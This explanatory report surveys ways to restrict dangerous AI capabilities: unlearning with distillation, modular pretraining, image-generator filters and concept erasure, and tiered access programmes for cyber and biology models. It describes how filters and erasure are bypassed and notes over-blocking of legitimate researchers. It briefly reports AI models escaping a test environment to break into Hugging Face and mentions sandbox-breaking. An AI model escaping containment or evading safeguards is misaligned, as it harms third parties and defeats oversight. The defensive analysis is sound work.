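Gradient masking has to start before pretraining, but *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for a model that already exists. The developer first suppresses the capability with ordinary unlearning, then distils the result by training a new model, starting from random weights, to produce the same outputs. The new model learns only from those outputs, in which the suppressed capability hardly appears.

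One of their experiments shows why the new weights are needed. They trained an ordinary model until its outputs were almost identical to those of a model that had never seen the unwanted material, but it still relearned the material quickly. When they trained a model with random starting weights to match the same outputs, it learned the material about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

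To save computing, the developer can damage the unlearned model instead of starting again from nothing:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (keep the old weights) to 1 (discard them). Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ makes the capability harder to restore but the repair more expensive.

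Lee and colleagues tested this on small models, removing Korean from one that also handled English, and multiplication and division from one that could also add and subtract. At its strongest setting, the method matched the tamper resistance of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But including the original model's training, the total comes to 1.6 to 1.8 training runs, compared with one for a developer who filters from the start. The extra computing is much smaller if the developer was going to distil the model anyway, as many do to get one that is cheaper to run.

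The results were weaker on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The method made hazardous knowledge from WMDP harder to restore, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the main reason is that they used only 0.015% as much text for distillation as was used in the original pretraining.

### Two versions from one training run

The model should still have the dangerous capability until the developer deletes the removable part. A provider could therefore give vetted virologists the full version and everyone else the reduced one, without paying for two training runs.

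Training a capability into a removable part doesn't work automatically. In Shilov and colleagues' first attempt, which used their standard settings, even the full version was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. They then enlarged the removable part and let biology articles update some of the shared weights. The full version's penalty fell to 30%, but the reduced version's also fell, from 99% to 88%, so the method removed less biology than the weak filter did. With the new settings, the vetted virologist would get a model that is worse at biology than an ordinary one, while the public's model would be better at biology than a filtered one.

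Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, came closer to the ideal. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each dangerous subject to every layer of the network. Part of each layer then computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_{\text{core}}$ the general component and $E_i$ the module for subject $i$. The switch $m_i$ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. Virology text always updates the virology module. In the main experiment, it also updated the general weights about half the time, which helps the model learn the subject but makes the separation less strict.

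In that experiment, the team trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. When a subject's module was on, the model predicted text on that subject about as well as a model trained on all the data, and when it was off, about as badly as one trained without the subject. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. Virology performance held up when all four modules were on.

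The team then removed the labels from half the training data. With the relevant modules off, GRAM predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through, so GRAM also removes capabilities better when labels are missing.

When all the labels were correct, a simpler method worked about as well. The developer trains a model on filtered data and then fine-tunes a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. The adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once, but a developer who trusts the labels and needs only one restricted subject may have little reason to choose the more complicated method.

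Two other proposals divide up a model differently. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes giving each source document its own combination of neurons. Switching these off removes most facts that appeared only in that document, but a dangerous skill will often draw on many documents. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) proposes adding private modules to a finished model that run only if the user is authorised. An operator can then verify that the restricted modules played no part in an answer. However, because the original model stays unchanged, this method can withhold new capabilities but not ones the model already had.

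### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. An attacker would care more about how capable a model is than about how far it trails an ordinary one.

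The team trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes. Their simulated attacker retrained the model on only about half a million tokens, far fewer than the 92 million in Shilov and colleagues' test. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but they fine-tuned existing models to prevent cheating on tasks, not to remove dangerous knowledge.

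Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. That training could put dangerous knowledge back into the general weights, or make the model rely on a module that the provider wants to switch off. The GRAM experiments measured text prediction, so they also don't show how much help either version would give a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

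A larger experiment may not solve the problem of overlapping knowledge, which affects modules as much as filters and forget sets. Vetted users could keep the full version, but the student would still lose any general biology that the developer moved into the virology module.

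## What have image generators shown about each placement?

Image generators are useful for comparing restrictions because developers have tried restrictions at every placement to prevent sexual and violent images. Failures are also easier to spot than in text, since anyone can see that a picture contains nudity, while judging whether a laboratory protocol would work takes expertise.

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image appears. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide the process.

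### Filtering the prompt

In 2022, OpenAI gave a small group of users early access to its image generator DALL-E 2. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* product page, the company's rules banned violent, adult and political content, and filters checked text prompts and uploaded images.

The filters refused some harmless requests. Anderljung and Hazell report that DALL-E 2 wouldn't draw "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat". They blame an imprecise filter, but since the rules excluded political content, the filter may have correctly applied a very broad rule. In that case, only a narrower rule would allow the request. A forum post, *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations*, reports a clearer mistake. DALL-E 2 refused the sentence "The Netherlands is known for its dikes" but accepted it with "dunes" instead, presumably because "dikes" resembles a slur. A better classifier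 could fix this kind of error.

The filters also missed indirect requests. DALL-E 2's system card (the developer's report on a model's risks and safeguards), quoted in the online essay *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, explains that users could describe prohibited content by naming things that look like it, such as ketchup for blood. It suggests training prompt classifiers on the images that prompts produce as well as on explicit wording. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports the same weakness in early versions of that model.

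Image generators can produce inappropriate images that the user didn't ask for. Early versions of DALL-E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images when asked for someone enjoying a picnic in a park. A prompt filter can't prevent this without also refusing harmless requests.

OpenAI also had ChatGPT rewrite prompts for DALL-E 3, for instance by removing the names of public figures. The user then gets a picture instead of a refusal, but OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting can change the meaning of a request. The early model sometimes drew public figures even when nobody had asked for them by name, so OpenAI added a check on the finished images.

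*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that early users had made over 3 million images. Of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% as possible violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. About 70% of the flags were therefore mistakes, which is a good reason to have people check them before closing accounts, as OpenAI did. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, the reviewers would have had only about 1,500 to check. But these were users OpenAI had chosen to trust, and the figures don't include violations that nobody flagged.

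### Checking the finished picture

An output filter can catch a prohibited picture however the user asked for it, if the filter recognises it. OpenAI built a classifier for DALL-E 3 to detect "racy" images, meaning those that might contain nudity or sexual content.

OpenAI first labelled the training images according to whether their prompts looked unsafe. Many labels were wrong because an unsafe prompt can lead to a safe image. The team then corrected the labels with an image classifier from Microsoft, after checking 1,024 images by hand to decide what score should count as racy.

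The classifier still tended to miss images in which only a small area was offensive. To teach it to look at individual regions, the team pasted racy images into harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area. They also pasted harmless images into other harmless ones, so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. Finally, they had the classifier score three crops of each image and used the highest score.

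The table shows the effect of these changes, each added to the ones above it. The hard set is 64 racy images, many with only a small offensive region.

| Version of the classifier | Racy images caught, early-user set | Racy images caught, hard set | Harmless images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels taken mainly from prompts | 73.5% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
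| Corrected labels | 89.8% | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| More corrected data | 92.5% | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Pasted images | 92.5% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
| Three crops | 93.9% | 78.1% | 10.4% |

Better training data reduced both kinds of classifier error. The classifier still wrongly flagged 10% of harmless images, which would be far too many for a public service. But that rate was measured on a test set and could be quite different in ordinary use.

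When the classifier detects a racy image, DALL-E 3 can generate the picture again instead of refusing, using the classifier to steer it away from racy content. Someone who asked for a picnic would then usually get that picture. On a set of prompts designed to produce unintended racy images, this reduced the rate of such images to 0.7%.

OpenAI still combines several checks. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one before a request reaches the image model, another on the text and images that go into the model, and a third on the result. The company tested the whole system with prompts written to produce prohibited images. With the main model, the system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, produced an acceptable image for 10.4% and showed a prohibited image for 0.52%. It blocked 16.3% of the violent prompts, produced an acceptable image for 83.1% and showed a prohibited image for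 0.64%. So the system relied much more on blocking for sexual content than for violence.

The previous version showed a prohibited image for 2.07% of the sexual prompts, about four times the newer version's rate, but the percentages fit a drop from four failures to one among 193 prompts. OpenAI says that none of the differences in prohibited images shown was statistically significant. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so nobody adapted their attacks to the system. The card doesn't report how often the system blocks legitimate requests.

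### A safety checker that users could switch off

Stable Diffusion, the open-weight model that Stability AI and its partners released in August 2022, also came with an output filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says the filter is a way to remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user" and that its settings "can be readily adjusted". The filter therefore helps people avoid such images, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to make them, since that person could switch it off. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version* notes that people who paid to use the model online still got content filters.

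A removable filter is still useful to a company that builds an app on the model and wants to keep explicit images out of it, but the company needs to know what the filter covers. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues found that the filter was poorly documented and easy to bypass. They had to reverse-engineer it to discover that it targeted sexual content and ignored violence. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) found that the filter produced too many false positives for detailed research on image safety, but thought it suitable for warning users and hiding possibly inappropriate pictures.

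### How filtering DALL-E 2's data amplified bias

OpenAI also removed sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the team first defined each category, collected a few hundred examples of images that did and didn't fit, and trained classifiers on them. To reduce false positives, people labelled images that the current classifier had flagged. To reduce false negatives, the team looked for prohibited images that the classifier tended to miss, then had people label similar images from the full collection.

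OpenAI's team set the filters' threshold low enough to catch nearly all prohibited images. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate OpenAI's rules. The team accepted this because they reasoned that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget.

To test the filters, the team used the same settings to train two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, first on the full data and then on the filtered data. The second version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it, though OpenAI doesn't say how much less.

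However, the filtered model was also more biased. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, but the filtered model drew almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, which helps to explain the difference. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

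The team corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. They trained another classifier to estimate whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of each image was

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, the remaining images are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. The formula gives each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat a weight of 0.75, which restores the balance.

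The team wanted the second classifier to pick up broad categories that the filter had affected, so it had to be fairly crude. A very accurate one could have learned the filter's own rule instead. After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" were within about one percentage point of zero. This is a good result for the balance between groups, but weighting can't bring back the variety of the discarded images, because it only makes the model learn more from the remaining pictures of women.

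For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters on sexual and violent images in the training data and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. This gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against generating images of women. Early versions could still produce racy images, so OpenAI had to rely more on the output classifier to block them. Only a company that runs its own model can count on an output classifier to make up for looser training filters.

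### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its users

According to *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, Stability AI filtered adult content out of the model's training data with a tool from LAION, which created the dataset. The model card that Microsoft hosts gives the cut-off as an "unsafe" score of 0.1 and calls it conservative.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said the aim was to prevent images of child abuse. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as telling users that an open model can't include both children and adult content, so the developer must remove one. He argued that a model that can draw both children and pornography may be able to combine them, even if no training image does. A hosted service could allow both subjects and check each output for the combination, but Stability AI couldn't enforce such a check on downloaded copies.

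The filter removed far more than pornography. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, although buildings, landscapes and wildlife had improved. After complaints, the company loosened the filter so that it removed fewer harmless images but still removed adult content, then fine-tuned the existing model on the new selection. The corrected version came out only a few weeks after 2.0, so adding harmless material back was fairly quick, as OpenAI had expected when it chose its own strict threshold.

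Many users called the changes censorship. One of them, quoted by Artnet News, asked, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" Users also disliked that the new model was worse at imitating particular artists and drawing celebrities, but filtering out sexual images didn't cause that. In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) reports that Mostaque attributed it to a change in how the system processed text and said the company hadn't filtered out the artists. The new text encoder, unlike the old one, hadn't learned from data with many artists and celebrities.

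Mostaque also pointed out that users could fine-tune the model to add adult content back. The Decoder reports that a group called Unstable Diffusion was planning to raise money for models without restrictions.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to remove a visual concept, such as nudity, from a trained model by fine-tuning it, given only the concept's name.

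At each step of generation, a diffusion model predicts how much of the current image is noise. It can make this prediction with or without a prompt, and the difference between the two predictions shows which way the prompt pulls the image. Concept erasure trains the model to go the other way. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, whose prediction is $\epsilon_0$, and trains the new model's prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ to match

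$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \;\approx\; \epsilon_0(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_0(x_t, t)\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ is the concept to erase and $\eta$ sets the strength. The term in brackets is the pull of the word "nudity" in the original model. With the minus sign in front, the same word now pushes the image away from nudity. Because the frozen copy supplies the target, the developer doesn't need to collect any explicit pictures.

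Gandikota and colleagues used a strength of 1 to erase nudity. They generated 4,703 images from an existing set of prompts and counted how many NudeNet, an automatic detector, flagged as containing nudity. They compared the erased model with Stable Diffusion 1.4, with versions 2.0 and 2.1, whose developers had filtered the training data, and with Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image during generation without changing the weights. This is a rare comparison of several placements on the same test, and the team reports that erasure worked well. But the prompts were fixed, so the test couldn't show whether different wording would bring the nudity back.

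Gandikota and colleagues claim that their method removes concepts permanently and that users can't circumvent it even with access to the weights. The claim makes sense in comparison with a safety checker, which is a separate filter that users can delete, but it is too strong in general. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model again, and later researchers found that users could sometimes reach an erased concept through adversarial prompts designed to get around the erasure.

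In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) suggest two ways erasure might work. It could make the model less likely to produce the concept at all, or it could interfere with how a prompt guides the model towards it. In the second case, the model may still be able to draw the concept if something else leads it there. They tested erased models with adversarial prompts and other probes, and looked at what the models drew in place of the erased concept. They found a trade-off between resisting adversarial prompts and avoiding side effects on other images, much like the one in unlearning for language models.

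*AEGIS* (2026) looks for the remaining weakness by comparing the noise that models predict for different prompts. It measures how much the prediction for "nudity" differs between the original model and the erased one. A large difference suggests that the word has lost its old effect. But the erasure may not carry over fully to synonyms or adversarial prompts, so the paper also measures how far apart the predictions for related prompts are in the original model, and how far the prediction for an adversarial prompt is from the one for the erased word in the erased model. A developer who tests only the word used in training could easily overestimate how much the model has lost.

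### Grok and photographs of real people

All these methods try to recognise a kind of picture, but some uses of image generators are harder to define. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people on the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. There were also reports of sexualised images of children.

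X restricted access first, on 9 January, by limiting image generation and editing through Grok on its network to paying subscribers. Payment makes a user easier to identify, but it doesn't show whether the person in the picture has agreed to its being made or edited.

On 14 January, X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that these applied to paying subscribers too. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. X did not say in the announcement whether it had changed the model or added a filter around it.

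Regulators had already begun to act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Filtering the training data would have been a poor way to prevent these images. A picture of someone in a bikini is usually harmless, and a model trained without such pictures would be less useful to a swimwear company. The harm in editing a photograph of an adult depends mainly on whether the person consented, which no classifier can determine from the picture. A provider can block all such edits of real people, as X said it had done, but this also stops people from editing photographs of themselves in the same way.

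### The EU prohibition

From 2 December 2026, the European Union will prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A company that runs its own model can try to prevent such output by checking the uploaded photograph, the request and the result, but a developer that releases its model's weights can't rely on these checks.

Sexual images of children are unacceptable whatever the user says about them, so a developer can try to remove the capability altogether, as Stability AI did by filtering out adult content. Intimate images of adults can be acceptable with consent, but a developer that can't check consent may have to give up some legitimate uses as well as harmful ones.

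## Can a capability be kept for some users and withheld from others?

There are many facts a model can't determine from a request, such as whether the person in a photograph consented to an edit, or whether someone probing a computer network has the owner's permission. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can ask for evidence of such facts before deciding what each account may do.

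*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes letting people use a model without ever giving them a copy. The developer has to restrict what users can do with the model and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argues that cloud services suit this approach better than software on the user's own hardware, because they give the developer more control over both.

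The approach fails if someone steals the weights. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the protections OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, include stricter isolation and encryption of the model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights).

### The parts of an access system

An identity check links an account to a real person or organisation. OpenAI combines these checks with monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity users, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. An attestation can't reveal whether someone is lying, but it may deter people who have a job or a company to lose.

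Account security matters because a thief gets whatever access the owner had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, a code that lets software use someone's account. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that OpenAI decided to require individual Daybreak accounts to use a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in, from September 2026.

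Monitoring an account requires the provider to keep records of its use. Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and keeps data from their use for 30 days. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* notes that paying users of earlier models could opt out of having their data kept, and that regulated industries need this option. Anthropic says it uses the records to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false positives, not to train models.

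A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given period. It slows down anyone running an automated search for a jailbreak or collecting a model's outputs to train a copy, but it does not stop a person who needs only one dangerous answer.

Bans come last because the provider needs grounds for them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company detects suspicious activity through automated tools, its own staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review what the user was doing, and the company bans the accounts involved, usually after the model has already given the user some help.

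### Sending a request to a weaker model

A provider can have a less capable model answer a suspicious request instead of refusing it. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answers and the user gets a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

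This makes a mistaken block less costly. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is misuse, $B$ the value of the strong model's answer to a legitimate user, and $H$ the harm that the same answer would do in the wrong hands. Let $b$ and $h$ be the same quantities for the weaker model. Switching models does more good than harm when

$$p\,(H-h) > (1-p)\,(B-b).$$

Refusal is the special case where $b$ and $h$ are both zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $H$ is 1,000 times $B$. Refusing is worthwhile if at least about one such request in 1,000 is misuse. If the weaker model gives legitimate users 80% of the benefit and attackers 20% of the harm, switching to it is worthwhile if at least about one in 4,000 is misuse. A provider with a good fallback can therefore set its classifiers to flag more requests. The advantage over refusing shrinks if the weaker model is also dangerous, or if it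 is too weak for the legitimate user's work.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that Anthropic later added around 150 more.

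Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it hadn't released such a model to everyone because doing so would require safeguards that were both strong and precise. Anthropic hadn't built them and, to its knowledge, neither had any other developer.

Fable 5 followed within days, on 9 June. By then Anthropic considered its safeguards good enough for general release, though it seems to have accepted strong safeguards that weren't very precise. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that over 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

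Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The September versions kept this arrangement. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company as calling them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards".

The public version, Fable, still has the capability, and Anthropic withholds it with classifiers and access rules. This is cheaper than training two models, and Anthropic can loosen a rule without retraining. But anyone who gets past the classifiers has access to all of Mythos's knowledge. They would get much less from a model trained on filtered data or one with the relevant module deleted.

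### Three levels of trust

Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Programme on 6 October 2026, and the programme now has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the tiers and a test of each. In the test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage attack exercises, five times each, under each user type's safeguards.

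| Access | Who can get it | What it allows | Exercises completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Code review, fixing known flaws, searching one's own source code for new ones | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security, including government teams | Authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | 34 of 50 |
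| Specialized Access | Verified organisations authorised to test power grids, flight systems and the like | Work on high-risk systems, with the fewest blocks | 67.6% |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the last figure as the model's success rate with no safeguards. Red Team Access therefore did not lower the model's success rate on these exercises, although it still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware.

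The safeguards blocked 46 of the 50 Defense Access attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. This is decent evidence that someone who gets into the lowest tier under false pretences can't easily use it to run an attack from start to finish. We can't learn much from it about whether honest defenders can do their work, because the exercises consisted of attacks. There were only ten different exercises, so all four successes could have come from the same one.

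Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within a few days, while Red Team reviews may take a few weeks. A company that has just discovered an intruder on its network can't wait that long, so it needs to have applied beforehand.

Anthropic has since widened access further. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one model in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a separate Life Sciences Verification Programme. The vaccine researcher from the earlier example may therefore be able to get the full model through an employer, while the student would have to use the public version.

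Large business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the Cyber Verification Programme, but only inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is close to Shevlane's idea of a tool used at arm's length, because customers get the results of the capability but have less freedom to direct it than in an open conversation.

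On 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector security teams in a part of Amazon's cloud built for government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) says approved customers can use it there even for work covered by US arms-export rules.

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with its most dangerous skills restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review but won't create exploits (methods or programs that take advantage of a flaw). OpenAI planned to give users in Daybreak more access later.

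OpenAI's security access program, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with looser safeguards, and Red adds models trained specially for cybersecurity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses some requests, such as testing live systems for ways to break in. These refusals come from the model's training, so OpenAI offers Red users a different model.

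OpenAI tested its models on requests it regards as sensitive, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2% through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol available through Red, completed 95%. Blue therefore gives its members little more help with this kind of work than the public gets, though it may help much more with ordinary defensive work.

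OpenAI's specialised models also differ in skill. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers on 5 November. It beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to an OpenAI statement in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). An outsider who got past Astra's safeguards would therefore have a weaker tool than those customers, which isn't true of Fable and Mythos.

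OpenAI also lets approved companies build its cyber models into their own security products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says these partners can use either tier, depending on their needs. The models can then reach businesses that would never apply to OpenAI directly, but OpenAI depends more on its partners to notice a suspicious customer.

### What sets off a restriction

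Both companies decide in advance which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the levels High and Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra meets the Critical level in cybersecurity because, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage.

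OpenAI has acted before it was certain of a model's capabilities. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to its system card. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says the company delayed the release. OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification in September.

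The reason for this standard is that success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's skills than failure. A model that breaks into a well-protected system clearly has the skill, but one that fails may just have been given poor instructions or the wrong tools. A developer that insists on proof of danger could therefore release a dangerous model because nobody tested it well enough. Under the stricter standard, the developer will sometimes restrict a model that would have been safe. This will probably happen more often as models improve, since it is hard to show that a generally capable model lacks one particular skill.

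Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with producing known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. The safeguards its risk report lists for known weapons are real-time classifiers, later review of stored conversations, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and protection of the model's weights.

Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so its safeguards mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic still gave Fable broad restrictions on biology, and Fable 5.2 continues to block most biology research tasks. How broadly the company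 restricts the area around a dangerous subject therefore affects users at least as much as the formal thresholds do.

### The cost to legitimate users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken block, not a false-positive rate. The limit is 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate of the weapons classifiers described earlier, but the two aren't directly comparable because Fable's safeguards cover many more subjects and a session can contain many requests.

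People who work on a restricted subject, such as security researchers, probably face a much higher rate of false positives, as toxicologists do with the weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", and says the company is trying to reduce false positives for people who want to write secure code.

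Axios reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates on the most capable models from different developers. When OpenAI announced Astra, it warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use the most capable models during the incident. He thought Daybreak Blue solved this problem. But some security researchers say Blue's limits still leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report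 cited by The Vanguard USA.

Anthropic has responded mainly by making its classifiers more precise. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

Anthropic also says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, more than half of the blocks in Fable 5.1 weren't needed to stop misuse. This figure is the nearest thing to a measured error rate for these models, and it fits the earlier calculation that most blocks will be mistakes when misuse is rare. But the figure relies on the company's own judgement of robustness, and early testers may not use the model as the wider public does.

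Fable 5.2 now sends blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so a biologist who triggers a safeguard should get a better answer than before. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

### What Anthropic found in its accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and work on weapons. Apart from one attempt to copy a model by training on its outputs, every case involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. None involved Fable or Mythos.

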